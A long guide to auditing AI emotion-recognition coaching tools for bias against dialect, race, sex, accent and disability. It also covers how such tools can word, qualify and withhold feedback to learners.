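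The researchers counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it at 0.05 or more. A practice tool might use a higher cut-off, such as 0.5, and so flag fewer remarks from both learners. But the low cut-off can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o-mini, which simply named the emotions it detected, had a larger ratio. Its average false positive rate for anger was 12%, or about three wrongly flagged remarks in 40 for one learner and about eight for the other.

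The systems also missed positive emotion. GPT-4o-mini overlooked joy in AAVE tweets four times as often as in the others.

Swearing explains part of the pattern. The outsiders' and systems' labels depended more on profanity than the in-group labels did, including on a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility. All four systems generally agreed better with the outsiders than with the in-group annotators, except when labelling love. Few candidates swear in interviews, so the gap may be smaller in an interview tool. But the systems' labels also varied with grammar, such as a missing "-s" in "she walk", which speakers still use when they are being polite.

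The study's main weakness is its labels. Three people can't represent a whole community, and about a quarter of the AAVE tweets were labeled by only one of them. Different panels labeled the two sets of tweets, so the choice of annotators may account for part of the gap. But the in-group annotators agreed more on anger than on any other emotion, with a kappa of 0.71, against 0.50 among the outsiders. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even if only half of the 406 AAVE tweets contained no anger, the 60% would have a margin of error of about seven points.

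The study's tweets were also written more than a decade ago. Slang has changed since then, and a tweet to friends is unlike an interview answer. The study is strong evidence that text classifiers can classify a dialect as anger, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is in any particular coaching tool, which the tool's developer has to measure.

### How to run the audit

1. **Choose the groups before looking at any scores.** Start with the people who will use the tool and ask what could change the signals it measures: dialect, first language, sex, age, skin tone, disability. Let learners describe themselves, and let them decline. Include combinations where numbers allow, because a tool may work for women and for older people but fail for older women.

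2. **Give every group the same task and equipment.** If one group describes quarrels and another describes holidays, a gap in anger reports shows nothing about bias. Also have everybody read a neutral passage aloud, which gives a comparison that needs no labels.

3. **Collect labels from people who know the group's norms.** Use about ten raters per clip, as for any impression label, and recruit them from the learner's own community. Then have people from the intended audience rate the same clips separately.

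4. **Run the complete tool at its real settings.** The cut-off, the prompt and the method for summarising a whole answer all affect the false positive rate, so a test of the underlying model alone isn't enough.

5. **Count errors for one emotion and one group at a time.** For anger, work out the false positive rate and the share of angry clips that the tool missed, then do the same for every other emotion it can name. Publish the counts with the percentages.

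6. **Collect enough clips.** Telling a false positive rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 clips without the emotion in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Clips from one learner resemble one another, so 200 clips from five people mostly describe those five. With five clips per learner and a modest resemblance (a correlation of 0.2), the requirement rises to about 350 clips from 70 learners.

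7. **Decide in advance which comparisons matter most.** Eight emotions and five comparisons between groups make 40 tests, and about two of them will look significant by luck. False anger should be near the top of the list.

8. **Repeat the audit whenever a component changes,** including a language model that the supplier updates without announcing it.

The two sets of labels in step 3 can disagree. Suppose a learner's own community finds her emphatic and cheerful, the interview panel finds her angry, and the tool reports anger. The tool has accurately predicted the panel's impression, but presenting its result as a fault in her delivery would be wrong, because the panel has misread her. A developer who collected only the panel's labels would not discover this, and would score the tool higher the more closely it reproduced the panel's prejudice.

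### Finding where a gap comes from

Once the audit shows a gap, the developer has to find its cause, because each cause needs a different repair.

The tool may measure some people badly before it estimates any emotion. Testers can check this by replacing the automatic measurement with a careful human one, such as a corrected transcript or a trained coder's record of facial movements, and running the rest of the system again. If the gap between groups shrinks, the automatic measurement caused that part of it. Equipment can also contribute to the gap. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, cites evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's.

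Testers can score the same output against both the in-group labels and the audience's. If the gap between groups is large with one set and small with the other, whether the system looks biased depends on which labels the developer trusts, and a better model won't settle that.

A buyer can seldom inspect a tool's training data but can test its effect by changing one feature of the input and keeping the rest the same. For example, a fluent speaker can rewrite 100 remarks from General American English into AAVE, and other AAVE speakers can confirm that the emotion is the same. If the tool's anger score rises, the model associates the dialect with anger. The buyer should also ask how many training clips each group contributed for each emotion.

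Such associations can form before anyone trains a model on emotion. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) describes classifiers built on older language models. One based on T5 gave high anger scores to test sentences about African Americans, and one based on BERT gave high fear scores to those about European Americans.

Pictures have similar patterns. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) examined 79,902 faces from a huge collection of web images that developers use to train AI models. A classifier disproportionately labelled men's faces as angry and women's as happy, but its accuracy on its own test set was 66%. Some of the association may therefore come from the classifier, which had learned from labelled pictures of men and women. An audit can't use automatic emotion labels as the standard for judging whether automatic emotion labels are fair, though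 this is a common mistake.

### Faces

Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) is the best-known early audit of emotion recognition from faces. According to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*, she ran the official photographs of 400 NBA basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Face++ gave Black players higher anger scores than White players, even after she allowed for how much they smiled. Microsoft's service gave Black players higher contempt scores when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as the smiles widened.

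In The Conversation's *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue reports that the average anger score on Face++ was twice as high for Black faces as for White faces, and the average contempt score on Microsoft's service was three times as high. She compares two smiling basketball players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White. Face++ detected both smiles but gave Collison an anger score nearly as high as his happiness score.

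These are old versions of the software, and Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion labels. The team photographs of professional athletes are also a narrow sample that includes no women. The study's method is still useful. It matches people on a visible behaviour and then compares their emotion scores. A developer can apply it by comparing anger scores between groups of learners whose brows a coder has marked as equally low.

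Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, tested two classifiers trained on AffectNet and RAF-DB, picture collections used to train many current systems. They ran the classifiers on FairFace, a large set of photographs labelled by observers for race. They then counted how many of the faces classified as angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were actually smiling or neutral.

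| Race, as observers labelled it | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

So negative labels were unreliable for everyone and much less reliable for most people who weren't White. The differences from White faces were statistically significant except for smiling Latino faces.

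The percentages are shares of the negative labels, though, not false positive rates. If the photographs of White people included more real frowns, the figures for that group would look better even with an unbiased classifier. The developer of a tool should measure what share of the neutral and smiling faces in each group gets a negative label.

Only 4% of the training pictures that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones. That scarcity is a plausible cause of the gap, but it also left too few pictures to check whether the labellers had been harsher on dark-skinned faces. The study therefore can't separate the effect of scarce data from that of biased labels.

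#### Multimodal language models

The results for multimodal language models are mixed. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) reports that GPT-4o was more accurate for White faces than for others on two versions of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, while people showed no such difference. Some of this gap may exist because GPT-4o's training data included the original test. According to *Measuring Emotion Perception Ability Using AI-Generated Stimuli*, such tests have historically used only White faces.

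Some tests have found no gap between groups. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* describes a study that compared three models on the eyes test with White, Black and Korean faces. It reports that GPT-4o scored well above the human average, with consistent results across the three groups. In the tests on posed photographs that EMHIC Global summarises, accuracy did not vary with the actors' sex or race, but the pictures covered a limited range of ages and ethnic groups.

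Those tests suggest there are no gross failures but provide little evidence about false anger. The eyes test uses only 36 photographs, none of which show anyone speaking. With so few photographs, a score of 83% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so a ten-point gap between groups could easily go unnoticed. The test also counts every wrong answer alike, so a model could score equally for Black and White faces even if its mistakes tended towards hostile words for one group and friendly words for the other.

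Bias can also enter through the prompt. Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, gave four open models 2,100 descriptions of events, such as a friend spreading rumours, and asked what emotion a person would feel. The prompt either named the person's race and sex, showed a photograph of a neutral face, or did both.

When the prompt named the person's race, the models chose anger about 34,300 times for Black people and 24,600 times for Asian people for the same events. When only a photograph indicated race, the differences were much smaller. The models could identify race from the photograph 77% of the time, so the researchers conclude that they mostly did not use it unless the text mentioned it. Even with photographs, the models chose anger most often for Black people with the darkest skin.

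The models were predicting what somebody would feel, which differs from judging how a learner came across, but the precaution is easy to take. A tool should leave a learner's race, sex, nationality and name out of the prompt that asks for an emotion, and it should not attach her profile or photograph when the model is judging only her words.

Sex made little difference in a similar test. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, swapped "man" and "woman" in 1,000 written descriptions of people in photographs and asked six models to choose from 26 emotions. GPT-5-mini showed no significant difference on any emotion. Across all six models, four of 155 comparisons differed significantly, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance.

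Those comparisons used totals, however. If changing "man" to "woman" turned "anger" into "sadness" in 20 descriptions and "sadness" into "anger" in 20 others, the totals would not change. A developer who runs a swap test should therefore also count how many individual answers change.

### Voices

Researchers studying emotion recognition from speech have compared the sexes more than any other groups, partly because many datasets record nothing else about the speakers. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, trained HuBERT and WavLM on the acted clips of CREMA-D, which also records age, race and ethnicity. They then estimated how much each attribute added to the models' error on each emotion.

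Sex had the largest effects, and their direction depended on the emotion. The models made larger errors on men's happiness and, to a lesser degree, men's fear, and on women's sadness and neutral speech. So it would be misleading to say that these models work better for one sex. A tool built on them might miss a man's enthusiasm and misjudge a woman who was speaking neutrally. These results complicate the summary in *CO-VADA* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which cites earlier work where such systems had a higher macro-F1 for female speakers.

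Age had a moderate effect, and race and ethnicity had weaker effects overall. For anger, however, race contributed more to the error than any other attribute in both models, and errors were larger for speakers who weren't White. The method measures the size of the error but doesn't separate false anger from missed anger, so this result is a reason to run the false positive test but can't replace it.

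The researchers also divided the clips at random, so the same actors' voices probably appear in both training and test. The gaps between groups could be larger for learners whose voices weren't in the training data. Because the actors in CREMA-D all say the same sentences, the test can't show any effect of dialect or word choice.

Evidence about accent comes mainly from speech recognition. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which recognisers made more errors for speakers of regional and stigmatised varieties of English. In automatically scored job interviews, commercial recognisers transcribed second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers. These errors carry over to any tool that estimates emotion partly from a transcript. An accent can also change intonation. A model trained on American podcasts may rate a learner's speech as flat if her first language has a narrower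 pitch range, and adjusting only for her average pitch won't correct that.

To test a voice tool for accent bias, a developer can ask people with different accents to read the same neutral passage twice, first plainly and then with mild enthusiasm. If the tool recognises the enthusiasm of some groups and not of others, it is responding to accent. The only labelling needed is a quick check that listeners from each speaker's own community can tell the two readings apart.

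### Learners whose expression is atypical

The audits above compare groups whose members mostly move their faces and use their voices in ways the software is built to recognize. Emotion software has had little direct testing on learners who don't, so the entries below are predictions from how the tools work, for a developer to check.

| Learner | How the signal may differ | What a tool may wrongly report |
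|---|---|---|
| Has paralysis on one side of the face | Only one corner of the lips rises in a smile | Contempt, for which a one-sided lip movement is the textbook sign |
| Has Parkinson's disease | The face moves less, and the voice may be quiet and even | Boredom, coldness or "neutral" |
| Is autistic | She may look away to think, or have unusual intonation or facial timing | Disengagement, or a mismatch between words and face |
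| Stutters | Sounds repeat or block, and the muscles around the mouth may tense | Nervousness, anger from pressed lips, or a high filler count |
| Speaks in a second language | She pauses to find words, and her intonation follows her first language | Doubt or coldness |

The description in each row doesn't fit everyone in that group. Many autistic people have no unusual intonation, for instance, and two people who stutter may sound quite different from each other.

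Some failures happen before the system estimates any emotion. Lin and colleagues note that speech systems assume a typical pause length, so a synthetic interviewer may talk over a learner who stutters or is searching for a word. The survey also reports that voice assistants often fail badly for people who stutter. If the transcript counts every repeated sound as a filler or a false start, the tool will give such a learner unhelpful advice to work on her fluency.

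Statistical tests work poorly for these learners because any sample will include few of them and they differ so much from one another. It works better to look at individuals. If a person with facial paralysis records ten pleasant answers and the tool labels most of them contemptuous, that is enough to show a fault. A developer should recruit several people from each row, pay them, and ask them to mark the errors in their own results.

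Recording a learner's own baseline can correct for a mouth that droops on one side at rest, but it can't make up for missing movement. A learner with Parkinson's disease, for example, may be delighted and show almost nothing that a webcam can pick up. The tool should let learners switch off scoring of their face, voice or pauses without asking why, and it should never try to diagnose them.

Some of these learners will still want to know how strangers perceive them. A man with Parkinson's disease, for example, may be practising because people keep assuming that he is bored. A prediction of strangers' impressions could be useful to him, provided that the tool describes it as a way people may misread him and not as his mood. Others will find the same message exhausting because they have heard it all their lives, so only the learner can decide whether to receive it.

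### What repairs have achieved

Researchers have narrowed some gaps without losing much accuracy, but the largest improvements weren't in anger.

| Repair | Measure of the gap | Before | After | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a GPT model with texts from many communities | False anger on AAVE relative to General American English | 2.8 times | 2.6 times | Average F1 of 0.59 and 0.56 |
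| The same | False disgust on AAVE relative to General American English | 2.9 times | 2.3 times | The same |
| Adding converted voices to the training clips | Difference in recall between men and women, all emotions | 0.278 | 0.233 | Macro-F1 of 0.651 and 0.653 |
| The same | Difference in recall between men and women, anger | 0.277 | 0.270 | F1 of 0.542 and 0.534 |

**More diverse training text.** The first two rows compare GPT-4o-mini with Latimer-4o-mini in the Los Angeles study. Latimer is built on a GPT model and trained further on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications, but it was only slightly better on anger. Such texts may teach a model about a community's history without showing it that a swear word between friends isn't hostile.

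Tsai and colleagues used voice conversion software, which makes a recording sound like another speaker. They paired clips that were easy for an early version of their model with clips that were hard for it, then gave each easy clip the voice from its hard counterpart and kept the easy clip's emotion label. Training on the same emotion in many voices is meant to stop the model from using the voice as a clue. The method doesn't need data on the speakers' sex or race.

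The researchers had deliberately made the training data severely imbalanced. In one set, men supplied 240 angry clips and women 12. The repair shrank the average gap by about a sixth and needed at least as many artificial clips as original ones. Converting randomly chosen pairs gave most of the same benefit (0.240), so a developer could skip the complicated selection step. The repair did almost nothing for anger, and the difference in how often the system reported anger for men and women rose slightly, from 0.097 to 0.104. These measures also leave out false positives, the errors that matter most to a learner.

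Adding dark-skinned faces to a collection that has few can help a great deal if the collection is small. In large, varied collections, balancing the numbers often doesn't narrow the gap between groups. It also can't correct prejudiced labels. If raters see anger too readily in Black faces, they may mislabel the added pictures too.

Having members of each group relabel the clips of their own group addresses that problem directly, but it is slow. If one set of 200 answers takes 50 hours of viewing, three groups take 150 hours, and training a model requires far more clips than auditing one. Dorn and colleagues used in-group labels to measure the gap but didn't retrain a system on them, so their study can't show how much retraining would help.

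A developer can easily add a prompt instruction telling a model to disregard bias. Herbert and colleagues tried this, along with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and concluded that meaningful reductions in bias require further training. Their evidence is weak, because the model they tried to repair had initially shown a significant difference on only one of 26 emotions. A developer who adds such an instruction should assume it does nothing until a swap test shows otherwise.

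*Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms* (Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao, 2022) compared audio, text and video, and found that text alone had the least bias and accounted for most of the systems' performance. This is a good reason to leave out the face. But a text-only tool can still be biased, as the Los Angeles tweets show, so it needs its own audit for dialect.

A higher cut-off for anger reduces false reports for everyone but misses more real anger. Separate cut-offs for each group could equalise the false positive rates, but the tool would have to know or guess each learner's race or dialect, and a wrong guess would create a new error. If no single cut-off makes false reports of anger rare enough in every group, the developer should remove the anger label. The tool can still show a learner when her voice rose and play her the recording.

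## Turning estimates into feedback a learner can use

An audit gives a developer error rates, but a learner sees only one message about one sentence and has to decide whether to believe it.

### How often a single flag is right

Suppose a learner speaks 200 sentences in a practice session, and listeners would hear anger in 10 of them. The tool catches 70% of the angry sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so it flags 7 angry sentences and 19 others. Only 7 of the 26 warnings, or about 27%, are right.

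As with Joan's 60 clips, most of the warnings are false because the emotion is rare, not because the system is especially bad. If its scores follow bell curves, its AUC is about 0.90, which looks good on its own.

The simplest remedy is to raise the cut-off. The table assumes that the scores for angry and calm sentences both follow bell curves with the same spread. A developer should replace the table's figures with counts from labelled recordings.

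| Share of calm sentences flagged | Angry sentences flagged (of 10) | Calm sentences flagged (of 190) | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 19 | 27% |
| 5% | 5.6 | 9.5 | 37% |
| 2% | 4 | 3.8 | 51% |
| 0.5% | 2.2 | 0.95 | 70% |

With the strictest cut-off, most warnings are right, but the tool misses about eight of the ten angry sentences. A learner who wanted to know whether she sounds angry could easily take the lack of a warning to mean that she doesn't.

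The strictest cut-off also produces about three warnings per session, which is roughly what coaches recommend. In *Probing Experts' Perspectives on AI-Assisted Public Speaking Training*, Fourati, Dragée and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 public-speaking coaches and held workshops in which seven of them examined two commercial tools. One tool, PolymnIA, offered a 13-page report on a single speech. A coach said she gives two or three comments at most, because trainees won't remember more. But always showing the three highest-scoring sentences would be a bad way to reach that number, because a learner who never sounded angry would get three false warnings every time.

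Another remedy is to add up the flags and comment only on the whole session. For example, the tool could keep the original cut-off and mention anger only if it flags at least 30 of the 200 sentences.

| Learner | Angry sentences | Flags expected | Chance that the tool mentions anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sounds angry | 0 | 20 | 2% |
| Sounds angry now and then | 10 | 26 | 21% |
| Sounds angry often | 40 | 44 | over 99% |
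| Never sounds angry, but the tool wrongly flags 22.5% of her sentences | 0 | 45 | over 99% |

Pooling works well for the learner who often sounds angry, but it usually misses the one who snaps now and then, and it doesn't show anyone which sentence to work on. It also makes things worse for the learner in the last row, whose false positive rate is the same as group B's in the earlier audit example. Pooling cancels random errors, but the tool makes the same error about her voice or dialect repeatedly, so these errors add up.

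Comparing the learner with her own earlier sessions solves that problem. If she always gets about 45 flags, another 45 doesn't suggest a change. But the comparison needs several sessions with similar tasks, and it detects only large changes. If a learner averages 20 flags over five earlier sessions, her count would have to rise by about nine to stand out from chance, which corresponds to about 15 more angry sentences. The comparison also misses lasting problems, so a learner who has sounded angry in every session will never be told.

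In the one workplace study that tried something similar, a personal baseline hardly helped. Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, ran face-analysis software on the computers of 15 employees of a technology company for a day while they kept a diary of their feelings. The researchers compared the two at 215 moments, classing each as positive, negative or neutral. The software's dominant emotion matched the diary 35.4% of the time, and guessing would match about a third of the time. Looking for departures from each person's usual expression raised the match to 36.3%. It reached 58.6% only after the researchers also counted negative and neutral faces as positive whenever the person was busy at the keyboard and leaning in. That rule came partly from interviews with the same 15 people, so it would probably do less well with others. The study tested felt emotion,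 not impressions.

A developer can also change the exercise so that the emotion is no longer rare. One idea Fourati and colleagues showed the coaches was to have learners put chosen emotions into a prepared speech and check whether software recognises them. If a learner tries to sound enthusiastic in 10 of 20 sentences and the error rates stay the same, the tool flags seven of those and one of the others, so seven of its eight flags are right. The task also resembles the acted speech on which these systems do best. The learner may learn to perform for the software, though, so people should judge some of the recordings too.

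### Four ways to word one moment

Joan talks at about 160 words a minute for most of an answer but speeds up to 208 for 12 seconds while she explains how she checked the dose. The tool could report this to her in several ways.

| Message | Evidence it needs | How Joan can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| "You were anxious." | Her own report, or proof that these signals track what people like her report | She can deny it, and the tool has no better evidence than her word |
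| "You sounded anxious." | Ratings from people who listened to such clips | She can ask who thought so, and play the clip to somebody |
| "About four in ten hospital interviewers would probably hear anxiety here." | Ratings from hospital interviewers, and a check that the predicted shares match real ones | She can play it to a few interviewers, or point out that she is preparing for someone else |
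| "You spoke 30% faster here than in the rest of your answer." | A transcript with a time for each word | She can count the words |

The first message makes the strongest claim and has the weakest support. In the Korean webcam study, the correlation between facial scores and reported anxiety was only 0.28. Joan knows how she feels better than the tool does, but wrong messages often influence people anyway. *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports an experiment in which 64 people saw readings from a skin sensor. Some saw the readings described as "alert and engaged", some as "stressed", and some with no description. The descriptions significantly changed how people judged their own emotions, even though participants had ways of testing the system. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about them that they lacked.

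The employees in Kaur and colleagues' study were similarly trusting. The next day, they judged the software accurate for 85% of the moments they reviewed, although it had matched their diaries about a third of the time. Their judgments also covered its record of their computer activity, which may have been accurate, and many had expected the software to fail. Still, a developer can't treat users' agreement with a message about how they feel as evidence that the message was right.

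The label "energised" is as unsupported as "anxious", even if a developer means to use this suggestibility kindly by telling every nervous learner that she was energised. A learner who finds out will have reason to doubt the rest of the feedback.

"You sounded anxious" is a claim about listeners, but it doesn't identify them. One employee in Kaur and colleagues' study was often labelled "angry" and blamed posture, explaining that they were short, sat far from the screen and looked up at it. The employee said that even friends remarked on the angry look. The label was wrong about the employee's feelings but matched the friends' impression, so "some people who see you working may think you are angry" would have been true and possibly useful feedback.

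The third message names the audience and gives a number. The number matters because a hedge such as "you may have come across as slightly anxious" can never be wrong, so nobody can check it. The number should be round, though, because ten raters can't distinguish four in ten from five in ten, and "41%" would imply more precision than they can provide.

Joan can check the plain observation herself, and EU law also distinguishes reporting a smile from reporting happiness. But she can't tell from an observation whether the speed mattered. A coach in the workshops objected that speaking speed means little by itself, and that a fast speaker might do better to pause longer than to slow down.

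Some tools leave that interpretation to people. *Improving Medical Students’ Awareness of Their Non-Verbal Communication* describes EQClinic, in which students interview an actor playing a patient over a video call. The software graphs 12 behaviours, such as smiling, nodding, volume and share of speaking time, but doesn't label emotions. The actor marks good and bad moments during the interview and adds comments. EQClinic's developers considered automatic grading "challenging, if not impossible", because the right amount of each behaviour depends on the type of interview and the doctor's style.

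ROC Speak, a website for practising speeches, divides the work in the same way. Its software measures smiles, movement, loudness and word use, and other learners interpret these measurements in comments (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2017, *Semi-Automated & Collaborative Online Training Module For Improving Communication Skills*). This is slower than an instant judgement because somebody has to watch the recording.

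A developer who can't arrange that can combine the last two messages in the table: "You spoke 30% faster here than in the rest of your answer. In our tests, about four in ten hospital interviewers heard nerves in passages like this one." Joan can check the first sentence by ear. The second requires tests on real interviewers, and a developer who hasn't run them should leave it out.

Feedback can also focus on the other person's emotions instead of the learner's. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), an AI coach improved behaviours such as validating someone's feelings and encouraging them to say more. A tool can detect these behaviours in the conversation without estimating how the learner feels.

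### When face, voice and words disagree

Joan ends her answer with "So we get on very well now." She smiles, but her voice is flat. Separate models might label her words pleasant, her voice unpleasant and her face happy. Many tools combine such estimates into one result, and a buyer may assume that combining them corrects whichever estimate was wrong.

Combining signals raises average accuracy, as the speech competition showed, but the signals agree in most of the clips being averaged. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) reports results separately for clips where the signals agree and clips where they conflict. A language model given the words, sound and picture was right in 90% to 98% of cases where the signals agreed and in 17% to 59% of those where they conflicted. In the conflicts, 41% to 83% of its answers matched the emotion in the words.

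*Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that other systems relied too much on sound. It tested them on 1,500 television and film clips, including 500 in which only the face showed the supposedly true emotion and 500 in which only the voice did. One model, Emotion-LLaMA, received the picture as 256 units of data and the sound as one, and the researchers suspected that the compact sound was easier for it to use. They retrained it with the sound unit repeated to match the picture's 256. Although the copies added no information about the speaker, the model then did better on the clips where the face was right.

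*Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with an image, a sound and a sentence that each pointed to a different answer, with emotion as one of four topics. The image was the most common basis for the answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and condition. In most conditions, fewer than 10% of answers acknowledged the conflict or reported all three signals. The puzzles were artificial, and the sentence was a separate statement rather than the speaker's own words, but the results suggest that a tool built on such a model will seldom tell a learner when its evidence conflicts.

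When a learner's face, voice and words suggest different emotions, which of them decides the label depends on the model and how its makers fed it data. If Joan smiles while speaking in a flat voice, replacing the model could change her label from "happy" to "annoyed" even though she behaved the same way.

Ordinary mismatches between voice and words do less damage. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, measured how far the two differed in acted speech, television dialogue and online monologues. For OpenAI's GPT-audio, a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatch raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25% when the model had the audio. That would raise an error rate of 40% to about 43% to 45%. They couldn't establish the effect for the other two model families on the dialogue and monologues. On the monologues,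 the effect for GPT-audio was just as large when it had only the transcript, so the mismatch score may partly pick out sentences that are hard to judge anyway.

In the television dialogue, mismatch was associated with fewer errors on angry lines but more on neutral ones, where an error means reporting an emotion that wasn't expressed.

According to research that Jing and Laban cite, people also find it hard to judge whether voice and words conflict, and tone often influences them more than words do. A tool that relies on the words could therefore reassure a learner about a sentence whose tone would worry her audience.

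Combining the signals better can't show which one is right, because that depends on whether the tool is estimating Joan's feeling, her expression or the impression she makes. If it is estimating her expression, the signals don't conflict, because she did smile, speak flatly and use pleasant words. Even Han and colleagues' "true" emotion was decided by majority vote, with one model labelling the sound and the picture separately and Emotion-LLaMA labelling the whole clip. Three people checked the labels, but the tested model had still helped to set the answers.

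When signals disagree, the safest message describes each one, for example, "You said that you get on well now. Your voice was quieter and flatter than in the rest of the answer." Retorio and other tools that flag a mismatch should avoid implying that the learner was insincere, because politeness, tiredness, a joke or a faulty transcript can also cause one.

### Whose manner the score rewards

Every score has a benchmark, and a learner improves her score by moving towards it. Several coaches in Fourati and colleagues' workshops saw this as the main danger of the tools. One warned that if a grid of fixed criteria guides everybody, speakers "will all become the same". Others described speakers with good technique who bored their audiences.

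Fixed targets would also have penalised some famous speakers. Fourati and colleagues cite a textbook that puts the usual American pace at about 120 to 150 words a minute. Franklin Roosevelt spoke at 110 and John F. Kennedy at 180, while Martin Luther King began "I Have a Dream" at 92 and finished at 145. A tool with that range as its target would have told Kennedy to slow down, and Roosevelt and, at first, King to speed up.

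The objection is more serious when the benchmark comes from one social group. If a company builds it from its best salespeople, and most of them are men from the same region, a woman with another accent will score lower for differences that may have nothing to do with selling. The tool will then coach her to sound like them. The learner usually can't discover this, because none of the commercial tools that Fourati and colleagues reviewed published its rules or thresholds.

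Learners may still need to know how their audiences tend to judge speakers. Haruka may want to know that purchasing managers in Chicago find her cold, even if she thinks they are wrong. Hiding this from her wouldn't make the managers judge her more fairly. One coach defended teaching a standard manner first and letting speakers develop their own style afterwards. Another said that the natural style has to come first, and a third starts from the client's own rhythm and tone. Nobody in the workshops tested which order works better.

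The reply justifies telling Haruka how a named audience reacts, but not giving her 62% for warmth. The audience's reaction is a fact she can use or ignore, while the score is a grade that treats the Chicago managers' taste as a measure of how well she speaks. If her employer requires a certain score, she can no longer ignore the reaction, and the distinction no longer holds.

A designer can test whether a tool adapts its feedback to the audience by changing the audience and scoring the same recording again. If the result stays the same, either the two audiences would judge the recording the same way or the tool is applying one standard to everybody. PolymnIA lets users choose an audience, and Poised lets them choose a goal such as "inspire", but Fourati and colleagues couldn't tell how either choice affected the feedback.

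The tool should also ask the learner how she wants to come across. ROC Speak lets each learner pick five qualities from a list of 23 for other people to rate her on. If Joan chooses "firm", and a panel is split between "determined" and "irritated", the tool can usefully tell her she is about halfway there. A tool that had only the panel's answers might tell her to soften her tone, which she doesn't want to do.

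*PresentCoach* (2025) describes a system that bases its coaching on example presentations. Examples can show a learner what to do more clearly than a number can, but a single example is a narrow benchmark. Examples from three or four good speakers with different styles would show her that she can choose how to present.

### Showing doubt and letting the learner check

Counts are a better way to show uncertainty than raw model scores. If listeners agreed with 27 of the last 100 anger warnings that the developer checked, the screen can display, "Listeners agree with about one in four of these warnings." If the developer thinks that rate is too low to show learners, they should raise the cut-off for warnings rather than delete the message.

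The count has to come from the messages learners see. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a finding that when a system answers only if it is confident, its confidence in those answers can still be very inaccurate. So a developer who raises the confidence cut-off has to count again.

Feedback should also name the second-highest-scoring emotion if its score is close to the highest. Joan's first message named only "irritated", although "determined" had scored almost as high. "Listeners might hear this as irritated or as determined" summarizes the estimate better, and it may be more helpful, since she can work on sounding determined without sounding irritated.

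Letting learners replay their recording matters more than how the feedback is worded. PolymnIA didn't let users watch their recording after the analysis, and a coach complained that its advice stayed abstract because "we no longer know what we did". In EQClinic, clicking a point on a graph starts the video at that moment, and ROC Speak similarly links comments to moments in the video. For Joan's 12 seconds, the clip should start a few seconds early so that she hears how the previous sentence led into the passage.

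If Joan reads "irritated" before she hears the clip, she will probably listen for irritation. The tool can instead play the clip, ask her how she thinks she came across, and only then show its estimate. *Mirror Hearts* (2023) explores the gap between the emotions that software recognises in learners' faces and those the learners report. Showing Joan's answer beside the estimate lets her see where they disagree, as long as the screen doesn't mark either as correct.

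Learners also want to correct the labels. An employee in Kaur and colleagues' study found that the software consistently labelled yawns as surprise, and asked to change the label. That request is reasonable when the label describes the learner's behaviour or feelings, because she should have the final say on those. When the label describes the impression she makes on others, her correction is another opinion, which the tool should keep alongside the panel's. If the tool retrained on her corrections, it would gradually learn to predict how she sees herself and stop warning her about how strangers might see her.

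Learners can also contest feedback by asking questions about it. *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025) describes CommCoach, a role-play system that lets managers discuss a single piece of feedback with the AI coach, flag a moment, or go back and try a different reply. Trying again is a good test of advice about wording, because the user sees how the simulated person responds, though a real employee may respond differently. If a language model runs the discussion, it can give a plausible reason for a wrong label, so its answers should point to a moment in the recording.

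### When the tool should give no feedback

The tool should usually give feedback after the performance, not during it. *PresentCoach* cites an earlier comparison in which structured feedback after a session helped reflection and lasting skill more than immediate alerts did. PolymnIA placed coloured boxes over the live picture as it detected gestures, and a coach remarked that people who watch themselves become less natural. Speakers in such a session also see their own faces, so the tool changes the behaviour it measures. CommCoach interrupts only when its AI coach classifies a moment as needing a comment, which suits a written or spoken role-play with natural breaks better than a speech.

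After the session, the tool should withhold an emotion label in these cases:

- The camera or microphone recorded too little to judge.
- The strongest signals conflict, and nobody from the intended audience has rated similar clips.
- Raters couldn't agree on the emotion when the developer tested it.
- The audit found too many false reports for any group of learners.
- The learner has switched off scoring of that signal.

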